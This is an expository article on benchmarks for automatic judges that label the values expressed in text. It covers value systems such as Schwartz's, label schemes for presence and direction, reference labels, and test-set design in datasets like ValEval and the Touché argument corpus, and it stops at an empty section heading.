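# Benchmarks for automatic judges of values in text: design, label quality and fair comparison

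## What a value judge is and what a benchmark for it contains

A value judge is an automatic system that labels the values a text expresses. Researchers use such judges mainly to study language models, the programs behind chatbots. They run a judge over thousands of a model's answers and count the labels to see which values the model expresses most often. A benchmark for value judges is a set of texts with value labels that people have assigned or checked, so that anyone can compare a judge's labels with theirs before relying on the judge for new text. The lists of values come from psychology, and the methods of labelling and scoring come from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text.

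### What counts as a value

Most of this research takes its concept of a value from social psychology. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an opinion on a particular tax is an attitude because it concerns only that tax. Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Each has a short definition; achievement, for instance, is personal success through demonstrating competence. A fixed list of values with their definitions is a value system. Another common value system consists of five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

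Almost any act bears on several values at once, which makes text hard to label for values. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working somewhat against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz (2022) also notes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and become aware of them mostly when two values conflict. A writer can therefore express a value without naming it or even noticing it.

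### Three ways to measure a model's values

The oldest way to measure people's values is to ask what matters to them. Psychologists do this with questionnaires, and researchers now put similar questions to models. In *Value Portrait* (2025), the model reads a reply that someone might give in an everyday situation and answers the question "How similar is this response to your own thoughts?" on a six-point scale, so nobody has to interpret its answer. The score for a value is the model's average rating on the items for that value, minus its average over all items.

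Questionnaires are easy to run, but they can be poor predictors of what a model does elsewhere. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the same models gave to value-laden replies to ordinary user queries. The questionnaire items contained far more words that revealed the value being tested than the ordinary queries did, and the models answered the questionnaires in socially desirable ways. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that results from the World Values Survey also vary with the prompting and sampling methods.

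A researcher can instead make the model choose. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) does this with everyday dilemmas that each offer two courses of action. Here too the answer needs no interpretation, because the researcher only records which option the model picked. However, the choice can depend on the order of the options. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented each pair of options in both orders and found that the order affected the choices of all 18 model configurations that met the paper's conditions for this test.

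The remaining way is to let the model write freely and look for values in what it writes. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ValueBench*, turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice, of the form "Should I do this?", and found that a model's advice could contradict its own questionnaire ratings. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, prefer free answers because they argue that questionnaires and multiple-choice tests mostly measure what a model knows about values rather than how it behaves. Free answers can also be too numerous for people to read, so an automatic judge has to read them. For example, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) starts from 150,000 random pairs of values and has language models write user queries that force a trade-off between the two values in a pair. Researchers cannot avoid the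 reading by asking for short answers instead, because the values inferred from those may differ. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values inferred from short answers and those inferred from long ones.

Chetvergov and colleagues tested how far the three methods agree by putting the same 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations and comparing the order in which each method ranked the ten values. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the median agreement was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Rankings from a standard 40-item questionnaire had almost no relation to those from free answers (0.04, from 14 configurations). Every figure for free answers depends on a judge, and a judge that misreads text would lower the agreement even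 if the model were perfectly consistent. The low figures therefore don't establish that models express different values in free answers than they do when rating or choosing.

### The judge's task

Yao, Yi and Xie, in *CLAVE* (2024), write the task as a function:

*y* = *F*(*x*, *v*), where *y* is "adhere to", "oppose to" or "unrelated to".

Here *x* is a text, *v* is one value with its definition, *F* is the judge and *y* is the label. An item, the unit to be labelled, is a text paired with a value, so one text makes ten items in a system of ten values.

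A judge's task can be illustrated with a page from a child's diary, an example from *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The child finds some money and gives it to a police officer, answers a difficult question in a maths class, enjoys the teacher's praise and hopes to do well in the next exam. Paired with achievement, the page gets "adhere to", because of the exam. Paired with power, it is most naturally "unrelated to". The found money is harder to judge. Ye and colleagues label it benevolence, and Schwartz does list honesty under that value. But Schwartz also defines benevolence as concern for people with whom one is in frequent contact, which hardly describes the unknown owner of the money. One could also argue for conformity, since social rules require people to hand in lost property.

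An example from *CLAVE* opposes a value, which nothing on that page does. A user asks for the best way to break into a house at night, and a model suggests looking for unlocked doors or windows. Paired with security, that answer gets the label "oppose to". *x* contains the user's question as well as the model's answer because the answer alone could come from a leaflet on home safety.

The three labels combine two decisions, whether the text refers to the value at all (presence) and whether it supports or opposes a value that is present (direction). Ye and colleagues separate these decisions. Their judge first estimates the probability that a value is relevant to a passage. If that probability is above one half and the passage takes a side, the score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. Otherwise the value counts as unmeasured, which is different from a score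 of zero. A passage about exams, for example, gives no evidence about tradition, but a zero would be included in the average as if the passage did.

Other judges produce different kinds of output. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) marks only whether each sentence expresses each of 19 values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) ask for the most prominent of the ten values, followed by two alternatives.

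### Expressed, held, good

A benchmark for value judges tests only whether the judge recognises the value a text expresses, not whether the writer holds that value or whether it is a good one. For example, one of the Russian texts in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* asserts that people should study and acquire knowledge on their own. The correct label is self-direction, even if the writer never studies or self-study is a bad idea. More than 300 of the 1,000 texts in that benchmark are messages that an earlier dataset had classed as inappropriate, and they receive value labels like the rest.

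A writer's own values are harder to establish. Schwartz points out that someone who names free speech as a goal for the country may be tolerant, or may be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Models pose a further difficulty, because the reasons they give may not reflect the process that produced their answers. *ContextAdapt* (2026) sorts the reasons that twelve language models give for their decisions into categories such as a professional rule, a general principle or plain moral intuition, and calls the result "stated justification" for this reason.

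The *STONIC* results show how much the values a text expresses can differ from the values a person holds. One of its collections of situations comes from *Value Portrait*, which links each reply to the values of the people who find it similar to their own thoughts. Chetvergov and colleagues compared those links with the labels of five automatic judges, which name the values a reply expresses. The typical correlation was close to zero for all five. The two methods measure different things, so this result does not show that the judges are bad at recognizing values. But even a judge with a perfect benchmark score could not establish whether a model "has" the values in its answers. That would take a further argument, for example that the same values recur across many unrelated situations.

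### Kinds of judge

Before language models, researchers measured values in text by counting words. A value dictionary lists terms for each value, and a program searches the text for them. Ye and colleagues show the weakness of this method with a sentence about a childhood goal of becoming a pilot. A dictionary assigns the sentence to self-direction merely because it contains the word "goal".

Many current judges are general language models prompted with a description of the task. The prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) gives a value's name, its definition and five labels from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". It also tells the model to judge a text by its intent, actions and attitudes, not just by phrases that profess the value. Such a judge needs no training data, and researchers can switch to a different value system just by rewriting the prompt.

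A fine-tuned judge is usually a smaller model given extra training on labelled examples. Ye and colleagues' judge, ValueLlama, is an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on statements paired with values. Many fine-tuned judges are encoders, networks that turn text into numbers for classification and do not generate text.

Some judges combine two models. In *CLAVE*, a large prompted model first reduces the text to a general idea, such as giving steps for an illegal act. A small fine-tuned model then assigns the label from the text, the definition and that idea. Advice on burglary and advice on holding a hostage share few words but yield the same idea, so the small model has less variety to handle. Ye and colleagues use a large model to split a long text into short self-contained statements, and ValueLlama labels each one.

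The argument for combining a prompted model with a fine-tuned one is that they have different weaknesses. Yao, Yi and Xie found that prompted GPT-4 did well on familiar categories of social risk but much less well on Schwartz's values, while a small fine-tuned model lost accuracy when the wording of the texts changed. Both models date from 2023, so the finding is weak evidence of how a current prompted model would perform.

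### Why the judge needs its own test

When a judge reports that a model's answers favour security, the result depends on both the answers and the judge, and the report alone doesn't show how much is due to each. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues ran five judging procedures over the same free answers. ValueLlama found no value in almost half of them, while FULCRA, another fine-tuned judge, found several values in 96%. Each agreed with a third procedure on the leading value in under a third of the answers. Some of this disagreement comes from design, since some procedures record the direction of a value and others only its presence. But a claim about the model's leading value would still change with the judge, and only texts with known labels can show which judge to trust.

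A judge's good record on other tasks does not show that it can judge values well. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 11 language models reproduced human judgements on 20 datasets, covering properties from grammar to toxicity. Agreement with people varied widely between properties. All the models also agreed with people less on machine-written text than on human-written text, and a judge of models' values has to read machine-written text. Newer models may well do better overall, but their performance on values still needs to be tested directly. *CLAVE* gives an example in which GPT-4 correctly assessed a model's refusal to encourage a killing under the heading of violence, but mislabelled the same refusal under security.

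### The parts of a benchmark

Building a benchmark takes a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. The builders choose a value system and settle its definitions. They decide whether a label records a value's presence, direction or strength, or only the most prominent value in a text. They collect texts and set some aside for testing. They recruit annotators to label the texts, write instructions for them and measure how well they agree. Then they need a rule for combining several people's labels into one, and a policy for items that annotators disagree on or mislabel. Only after that can they choose a score, compare different kinds of judges and, if a judge is meant to replace human annotators, test whether it is good enough to do so.

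*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) and the Russian study made these decisions quite differently.

| Decision | Mirzakhmedova and colleagues | Chetvergov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value system | 54 values in 20 categories, adapted from Schwartz | Schwartz's ten values |
| What a label records | every value behind an argument | the most prominent value only |
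| Texts | 9,324 arguments from six sources | 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 per value |
| Use of the texts | training, validation and testing | testing only |
| Human labelling | three crowdworkers per argument | two annotators per text |
| Source of the reference label | the crowdworkers' labels | agreement between two models, with a human check |

The reference label, in the last row, matters most for the scores. It is the label that a benchmark treats as correct, and a judge earns credit by matching it. Usually it combines the labels of several annotators, often by majority. In the Russian benchmark, two language models proposed the reference label, and two people then labelled each text independently. Both people chose the reference label for 611 of the 1,000 texts, one of the two did so for 339, and neither did for 50. On the other 389 texts, a judge loses a point for disagreeing with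 the reference label, even though at least one person also disagreed with it.

Some researchers doubt that a single correct label always exists. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to label social media posts, including one about how not every disability is visible. The annotators all saw strong concern for equality in that post, and none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be modest about what one can tell of other people, while others barely saw that in it. Epstein and colleagues regard both readings as valid. For this post, a benchmark with one reference label per item can fairly test a judge on equality and tradition, but its humility label would only test whether the judge agrees with the majority.

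## Choosing a value system and defining the labels

The value system limits which values a benchmark can record. If the system has no entry for freedom, annotators cannot label a text with freedom, and later analysis cannot recover the missing labels. The label scheme adds a further limit because it determines how much information each label records about a value.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Two values lie close together if a single act can easily serve both, and far apart if serving one tends to work against the other. Defying authority, for example, fits both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. The circle also has four broader regions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation)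 lies opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) lies opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

The borders between Schwartz's ten values are a convention. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) compare the circle of values to a colour wheel and recall that Schwartz had called his division of it arbitrary. Even careful annotators will therefore disagree about some sentences that fall between two neighbouring values, just as people disagree over whether turquoise is blue or green.

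Opposite values are easier to tell apart, but annotators still have to label each one separately. Schwartz names tradition and hedonism as a pair that conflicts almost everywhere, yet a text that attacks tradition may have nothing to do with pleasure. Values opposite each other on Schwartz's circle also do not always conflict the most.

### Nineteen values, and fifty-four

Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, because the broad ones mixed motives with different effects. In data from Italy, Spain and Germany, for example, people who cared about the security of society tended to see immigration as harmful, while concern for their own safety made no difference.

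| Ten values | Short definition | Refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | thinking and acting independently | thought; action |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | stimulation |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | hedonism |
| Achievement | success through showing competence | achievement |
| Power | status, control of people and resources | dominance; resources; face (shared with security) |
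| Security | safety and stability | personal; societal |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking norms | rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | respect for cultural and religious customs | tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | welfare of people one is close to | caring; dependability |
| Universalism | welfare of all people and of nature | concern; nature; tolerance |

Narrower values give annotators more guidance, especially when they come with rules for borderline cases. Webis' *Human Value Detection 2024*, which describes a competition for automatic value judges, includes several such rules. A writer's worry about their own health counts as personal security, while a worry about the health of a whole group counts as societal security. A mention of budgets or costs counts as power over resources only if it is an important part of the argument.

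Other rules depend on information the text may not contain. Protecting a group counts as societal security if the motive is to avert danger, and as universalism if it is empathy or justice. A sentence such as "The city must protect women who walk home at night" states no motive, so the annotator has to guess.

A longer list also leaves fewer examples of each value. In the political texts of *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), 512 test sentences are labelled with self-direction in action but only 171 with self-direction in thought. Some of the narrow values are hard to measure reliably even with questionnaires. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* reports how consistently people answered the questions for each of the 19 values, with 1 as perfect consistency. Concern for nature scored highest, at 0.87, and humility lowest, at 0.59.

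Mirzakhmedova and colleagues gave their annotators concrete phrases instead of abstract definitions. For each argument, annotators answered yes or no for each of 54 values, such as "be creative", "have privacy" and "have a comfortable life". These values fall into 20 categories, which are the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory plus objectivity, which covers being logical and having an objective view.

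Such questions are easy to understand, but three annotators had to give 774,360 answers to cover 54 questions for each of 4,780 new arguments. Some values also applied far more often than others, from 24% of all arguments in the dataset for "be just" to 0.4% for loyalty to friends. Grouping the values into categories also requires choices. For example, "have good health" falls under personal security, although Schwartz and colleagues found that the health question in an older survey lay far from security in 45% of 255 samples.

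### Moral foundations, risk categories and open lists

The five moral foundations describe moral intuitions, whereas Schwartz's values describe goals in general. Each foundation pairs something good with its violation: care with harm, fairness with cheating, loyalty with betrayal, authority with subversion, and sanctity with degradation. The list is short enough to remember easily, and some texts are easy to match to a foundation. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 16 datasets under four moral and value frameworks, gives the example of a tweet that tells parents to teach their children to obey the law. The annotators marked this tweet for authority.

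The moral foundations do not cover ambition, pleasure, curiosity or freedom. Two of the datasets in *MoVa* add liberty as a dimension, but adding a label does not guarantee that annotators will use it. For example, the annotators did not mark liberty for the statement that people should be free to choose their relationships, although the model did.

Lists of social risks name harms instead of goals. The best-known source in this field is BeaverTails, a dataset of models' answers to hostile questions, sorted into 14 categories such as hate speech and financial crime. Yao and colleagues use these categories in *CLAVE* alongside Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. Annotators only have to decide whether an answer does a particular kind of harm, so the labels contain a good deal of information about harmful answers but almost none about harmless ones.

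*CLAVE* offers a rough comparison of how hard the three systems are for people. The combined answers of three crowdworkers matched the reference label on 86% of the risk items, 86% of the moral foundation items and 60% of the Schwartz items. On a second collection of texts, from different sources, the crowdworkers reached 89% for Schwartz's values and only 49% for the foundations. The difficulty evidently depends on the texts at least as much as on the value system. The risk items also had two possible labels and the others three, so a chance match was more likely for the risk items.

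A builder can also do without a fixed list and let annotators or models name values in their own words. Such an open list can include rights and duties, as the ValuePrism dataset does. A right to privacy or a duty to keep promises fits awkwardly among Schwartz's goals, so an open list can record things that his system would miss. However, open labels are hard to count, because one annotator may write "fairness" and another "equal treatment". In *CLAVE*, Yao and colleagues used a large model to extract general ideas from texts. Many of the ideas differed only in wording, so the researchers grouped similar ones by computer and kept one from each group. Any such procedure requires a decision about how similar two phrases must be to count as one value.

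### One value or several

Chetvergov and colleagues record only the most prominent value in each text of their Russian benchmark. This gives every text exactly one label and makes judges easy to compare, but it discards every other value in the text. The annotators also had no option for "none".

How much information a single label discards depends on the length and type of the text. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses single sentences labelled with the refined 19 values. About half express no value, and the rest have about 1.1 values on average. Only 901 of the 7,402 test sentences with at least one value have more than one, so a single label would lose little there, provided that it could also be "none". But Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found at least two of their 54 values in 94% of arguments, and a single label would discard most of what their annotators recorded.

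When a benchmark allows several labels, a judge can assign them together or one at a time. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label Reddit comments for the five moral foundations, first in five separate requests and then in one. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses labels or adds wrong ones. Using a single request raised the score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43 and for sanctity from 0.14 to 0.38. The model is from 2024, so the gain may differ in size for current models, but the result shows that a benchmark should state whether a judge sees one value at a time or the whole list.

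### Presence and direction

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov and colleagues do not average judges' scores for a value's presence with their scores for its direction, because a text can give a value a great deal of attention and still oppose it. Suppose that presence is 1 or 0, that direction runs from +1 for support to −1 for opposition, and that a researcher enters 0 where there is no direction to record. If the sentence "The old customs only hold this village back" scores 1 for the presence of tradition and −1 for direction, its average is 0, the same as for a sentence that has nothing to do with tradition.

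| Sentence | Presence of tradition | Direction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We should keep our grandparents' customs alive." | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| "The lecture compared wedding customs in two villages." | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "The old customs only hold this village back." | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "The bus leaves at nine." | 0 | none, entered as 0 | 0 |

The average gives the attack on tradition the same score as the sentence about the bus. A model that attacked tradition in every answer would also get the same score as one that never mentioned it. Keeping the two numbers separate shows that the first model mentions tradition in every answer and always opposes it, while the second never mentions it.

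The labels "adhere to", "oppose to" and "unrelated to" in *CLAVE* distinguish these cases, but none clearly fits the lecture on wedding customs, which is about tradition but takes no side. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) adds a fourth state for such neutral mentions. Its judge first decides which of the ten values are present in a text, then scores each of these +1, −1 or 0, where 0 marks a neutral mention. Absent values get a separate symbol.

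Whether the fourth state is worth having depends on the research question. Rakshit and colleagues merge neutral and absent values when they compare a model's advice with its stated preferences, which the model gives as "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage". They keep the two apart when they study which values a model mentions in its reasoning but drops from its answer, because a neutral mention still counts as a mention. Separate labels can be merged later, but splitting a combined label requires annotating the texts again.

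The Webis competition and *ValuesML* (Russo, Battaglia and colleagues, 2026) use a different pair of labels, "attained" and "constrained". For *ValuesML*, experts labelled 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. A value is attained if what the sentence describes helps to fulfil it, and constrained if what the sentence describes stands in its way. These labels are not equivalent to "adhere" and "oppose". "The flood left 300 families homeless" describes a constraint on security, but the writer doesn't oppose security. Conversely, in the sentence about the village, the customs are arguably still alive, but the writer wishes they were not. Converting "constrained" into "oppose" would therefore wrongly label people who report disasters as opposing security.

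The competition's file format shows how to store presence and direction in two numbers without mixing them up. For each sentence and value, a judge gives a number *a* for attained and a number *c* for constrained:

presence = *a* + *c*, and direction = *a* / (*a* + *c*).

The value counts as present if the sum *a* + *c* is at least 0.5, and as attained if the ratio *a*/(*a* + *c*) is at least 0.5. With *a* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, the sum is 0.3, so the judge predicts that the value is absent. The ratio is 0.33, so if the value is actually present, the judge's answer for direction is "constrained". In the reference labels, 0.5 in both columns marks a value that the sentence mentions without making clear whether it is attained. These cases count in the test of presence but not in the test of direction.

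Some researchers only need to know whether a value is present in a text. *Beyond Independent Labels* counts a value as present if the annotators marked it as either attained or constrained. This suits a study of which values occur together, but a judge trained on these labels can't distinguish model answers that favour a value from those that attack it.

### Moving labels from one system to another

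Benchmark builders often want to reuse texts already labelled under another value system. An example from *CLAVE* shows what can go wrong. In it, a model refuses to encourage a killing, calls the user's plan dangerous and suggests finding other interesting things to do. The table gives the most natural labels for this refusal under three systems, next to those for a soup recipe.

| System | The refusal | A soup recipe |
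|---|---|---|
| 14 risk categories | violates none | violates none |
| Schwartz's ten values | adheres to security, arguably to stimulation | unrelated to security and stimulation |
| Five moral foundations | adheres to care | unrelated to care |

*CLAVE* keeps "adhere to" and "unrelated to" as separate labels for Schwartz's values, but merges them into "not violate" for some other value systems, including the risk categories. A refusal that adheres to a value and a recipe that is unrelated to it then get the same label, which makes it impossible to recover the original two.

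The other mappings fail because the categories in the two theories don't match. Care covers harm to anybody, whereas Schwartz divides it among benevolence (concern for people one is close to), universalism (concern for everyone) and security (safety). A rule that turned care into benevolence would mislabel the refusal, since nothing suggests that the intended victims are close to the model. Mapping in the other direction would leave the suggestion to do something interesting without a label, because no foundation corresponds to stimulation. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* makes the general point that the two theories address different constructs.

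Even converting the refined 19 values back to the original ten requires some decisions. Schwartz and colleagues expect that combining neighbouring values will recover the ten, but face lies between power and security, so someone has to decide where to put it. Achievement is in both lists, but its later definition drops competence and keeps only success in the eyes of others. Combining values can also obscure whether a text supports or opposes them. "You may think what you like, but you will do as you're told" allows self-direction in thought and restricts it in action. The ten-value system has a single value for both, which the sentence supports and opposes at once.

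A mapping between label schemes is still useful for finding suitable texts. Yao and colleagues took items for their benchmark from datasets with other label schemes, including a set of moral norms that they matched to the closest foundation. They then hired annotators to label or relabel every item. Chetvergov and colleagues also drew on existing collections for *STONIC* but did not treat the original annotations as Schwartz labels.

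### Whose values the list covers

The case for a universal list of values starts from needs that people have everywhere. Schwartz derives each of his values from at least one of three: the bodily needs of individuals, the need for people to coordinate, and the need for groups to survive. There is also a lot of questionnaire evidence. To find the 19 values, Schwartz and colleagues examined answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. They then tested the new list on 6,059 people in ten countries. Most of the participants were students, and none of the countries were in East Asia, Africa or Latin America. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have since filled one of these gaps. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, they gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China and recovered all 19 values and the four broader groups.

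Other results are less favourable. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier studies of the European Social Survey that could separate only seven of the ten values across countries. Even for those seven, the countries' averages may not be comparable. The survey has just 21 questions, about two per value, which may partly explain these results.

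A list of values can also split what a culture regards as a single value. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, found 34 articles that used Schwartz's theory and 13 on filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents. Under the refined list, the sentence "She gave up a job abroad to look after her father" could be labelled as benevolence, because she cares for a relative, as interpersonal conformity, which in the Webis guide includes respect for elders, or as tradition. A judge could reasonably choose any of these labels, but the resulting value profile would not show that the model had written about filial piety.

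For a benchmark, the main weakness of the evidence for universality is that it comes from questionnaires. It shows that people in many countries have priorities that fit the same circle, but not that they would find the same values in the same text, which is the assumption behind reference labels. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues collected some arguments from a Chinese website and some from Islamic religious texts, but all the annotators had a Western background. Their labels can be used to test whether a judge reads such arguments as Western annotators do, but not whether it reads them as Chinese or Muslim readers would.

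For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who filled in value questionnaires and stated their priorities in concrete situations. The questionnaires predicted those priorities only weakly, and the communities differed over which situations revealed their values. These results suggest that each community should choose and label its own texts, though they are not a reason to reject a shared list of value names. However, before participants saw any situation, a filter removed those that did not engage a value from one of four established frameworks, including Schwartz's, so a value outside all four had little chance of being found.

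Builders who keep a fixed list of values can find out what it misses by letting annotators choose "another value" and name it. If annotators from one community choose that option much more often than others do, the list covers the values they find in the text less well, and the names they write are candidates for new entries.

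## Choosing the texts and the test sets

A judge's score on a benchmark applies only to texts similar to those in the benchmark. A judge that labels newspaper editorials well may still mislabel a chatbot's advice on a quarrel between neighbours, because the two kinds of text express values in different ways. Benchmark builders therefore need to know what kinds of text a judge will read before they choose texts for the benchmark.

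Benchmark designers also have to divide the texts into training, validation and test sets. Developers use the training set to fine-tune a judge and the validation set to adjust it, for example to choose between prompts. They should leave the test set alone until the end, when they use it to score the judge. A test set from the same sources as the training set shows how well the judge handles familiar kinds of text. A shifted test set, which deliberately differs in wording, source or topic, shows whether that ability carries over to other texts. Among benchmarks for value judges, the argument dataset of Mirzakhmedova and colleagues and ValEval, which Yao and colleagues published with *CLAVE*, contain both kinds of test set.

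### Arguments from six sources

Each text in the argument dataset consists of a conclusion, a premise and a stance, which records whether the premise supports or opposes the conclusion. In one example, the conclusion is that economic sanctions should end, and the premise against it is that sanctions provide security and fair treatment. The 9,324 arguments come from six sources.

| Source | Texts | Training | Validation | Test |
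|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM collection | arguments by crowdworkers on 71 controversial topics | 4,576 | 1,526 | 1,266 |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | comments on proposals on a public debate website | 591 | 280 | 227 |
| Group Discussion Ideas | pros and cons of topics in the Indian news | 226 | 90 | 83 |
| Zhihu | answers from a Chinese question-and-answer website | – | 100 | – |
| Nahj al-Balagha | Islamic religious texts | – | – | 279 |
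| *The New York Times* | editorials from the pandemic | – | – | 80 |
| Total | | 5,393 | 1,996 | 1,935 |

The first three sources make up the main dataset of 8,865 arguments. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues divided these at random, but kept all arguments with the same conclusion in the same set. Many arguments share a conclusion, and the 7,368 in the IBM collection have just 71 conclusions among them. If arguments about sanctions appeared in both the training set and the test set, a fine-tuned judge could learn that this topic usually involves the security of society, and assign that label regardless of the premise. To prevent such overlap, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues left out 651 arguments from an earlier version of the dataset, because the conclusions of those arguments now belonged to the test set.

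The rule also leaves the test set with few topics. Ten conclusions from the IBM collection account for 1,266 of the 1,576 arguments in the main test set, or 80%. A judge's score therefore depends heavily on these ten conclusions, and choosing ten others could change it much more than one would expect from the number of arguments.

The other three sources form a supplementary set of 459 arguments, used only for validation and testing, which differ from the main ones in style and moral reasoning. The builders had to edit many of these texts into arguments. From the Nahj al-Balagha they took 181 premises word for word and distilled another 121, worked out the conclusions themselves, and reworded a few premises to oppose their conclusions. They left out 23 unclear arguments. From 12 editorials in *The New York Times* they kept the 80 arguments that seemed especially clear. The supplementary set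 is tidier than its sources, so a judge that does well on it may still do poorly on a whole editorial or sermon.

### The three test sets in ValEval

ValEval has 13,037 items under three value systems. Each system has a training set and three test sets. The table gives the number of items in each set and, in brackets, how similar each test set's vocabulary is to the training set's.

| Value system | Training | Original test | Perturbed test | Generalization test |
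|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social risks | 2,800 | 1,000 (0.82) | 668 (0.73) | 397 (0.51) |
| Schwartz's ten values | 2,463 | 1,000 (0.87) | 603 (0.79) | 406 (0.61) |
| Five moral foundations | 1,500 | 1,000 (0.88) | 800 (0.77) | 400 (0.52) |

To calculate the similarity, Yao and colleagues turned each set into a list of word weights. A word has a high weight if it is frequent in the set but uncommon in texts generally. For two lists *a* and *b*,

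similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching weights and |*a*| is the length of *a* as a vector. The result is 1 if the two sets use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

The original test set comes from the same source as the training set. For social risks, the source is BeaverTails, which pairs hostile questions with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. For Schwartz's values it is Value FULCRA, which also pairs hostile questions with models' answers. For the moral foundations it is DeNEVIL, a collection of paragraphs that models wrote. The generalization set comes from a different source. For social risks and Schwartz's values, Yao and colleagues used Do-not-Answer, a set of questions for testing whether models refuse harmful requests. For the moral foundations they used Moral Stories,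 in which people in everyday situations either follow a norm or break it.

To make the perturbed test set, a language model altered original test items in two ways, and people removed unreasonable alterations. The first kind of alteration uses synonyms, paraphrase or repetition to change the wording but keeps the label. For example, one answer's advice to "take a break and regroup" became "take a moment to relax and reassess". A fine-tuned Llama model labelled the original answer correctly and the reworded one incorrectly.

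The second kind changes as little of the text as possible while reversing the label. In one ValEval story, for example, a mother turns down her dream career because it would take her away from her children, and the annotators labelled her decision as adhering to care. If she accepted the job instead, most of the text would stay the same but the label would have to change.

The two alterations reveal opposite weaknesses. A judge that depends on particular words will fail when the wording changes. A judge that goes by topic will pass that test, but it will give the mother's story the same label whatever she decides. Yao and colleagues report one score for both kinds of alteration, so the score does not show which weakness a judge has. Separate scores would show this. A benchmark could also give credit only if a judge labels both the original and the altered version correctly.

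### What a lower score on shifted texts means

Judges often score lower on shifted texts, but the size of the drop can be misleading. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 on their training set. Its F1 score was 0.53 on the main test set, 0.35 on the Nahj al-Balagha arguments and 0.28 on those from *The New York Times*. The score of a baseline that assigns every value to every argument also fell, from 0.26 to 0.13 and 0.15. The baseline's score depends only on how common the values are, so part of Llama-2's drop must come from most values being rarer in the shifted texts.

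Small test sets make the comparison even less certain. Only one of the 80 arguments from *The New York Times* draws on hedonism, while more than 30% draw on personal security. The two values count equally in the average over all values. A judge that finds hedonism in that one argument and nowhere else can raise its average by about 0.05.

A much larger drop came from a change of benchmark. In *Overview of Touché 2024*, Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024) report the results of the Webis competition, which used the *ValuesML* texts. They included, without retraining it, the model that had won the previous year's competition on the argument dataset. Its F1 score fell from 0.56 to 0.20, below the 0.24 of a simpler model trained on the new texts. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that value judges are not yet robust across genres. That is plausible for the fine-tuned encoders they tested, but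 the genre was not the only change. The new items were single sentences instead of arguments, experts had replaced the crowdworkers, and most values were much rarer.

Unfamiliar vocabulary does not always make texts harder to judge. On ValEval, almost every judge scored higher on Schwartz's values in the generalization set than in the original test set, even though the generalization set is less similar to the training set. This is probably because the answers to requests for dangerous help in the generalization set are often plain refusals, which are easy to label.

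Whether a test set is shifted also depends on the judge. ValEval's original test set resembles the training data of a judge fine-tuned on ValEval, but Chen and colleagues count it as new for their prompted models, which had no such training. Outsiders usually can't tell how new it is for a commercial model, because developers rarely disclose the texts they trained it on. Benchmark builders can make a drop in scores easier to explain by changing one feature at a time, such as genre, while keeping the annotators, the label scheme and the frequency of each value the same.

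### Whose texts, and in reply to what

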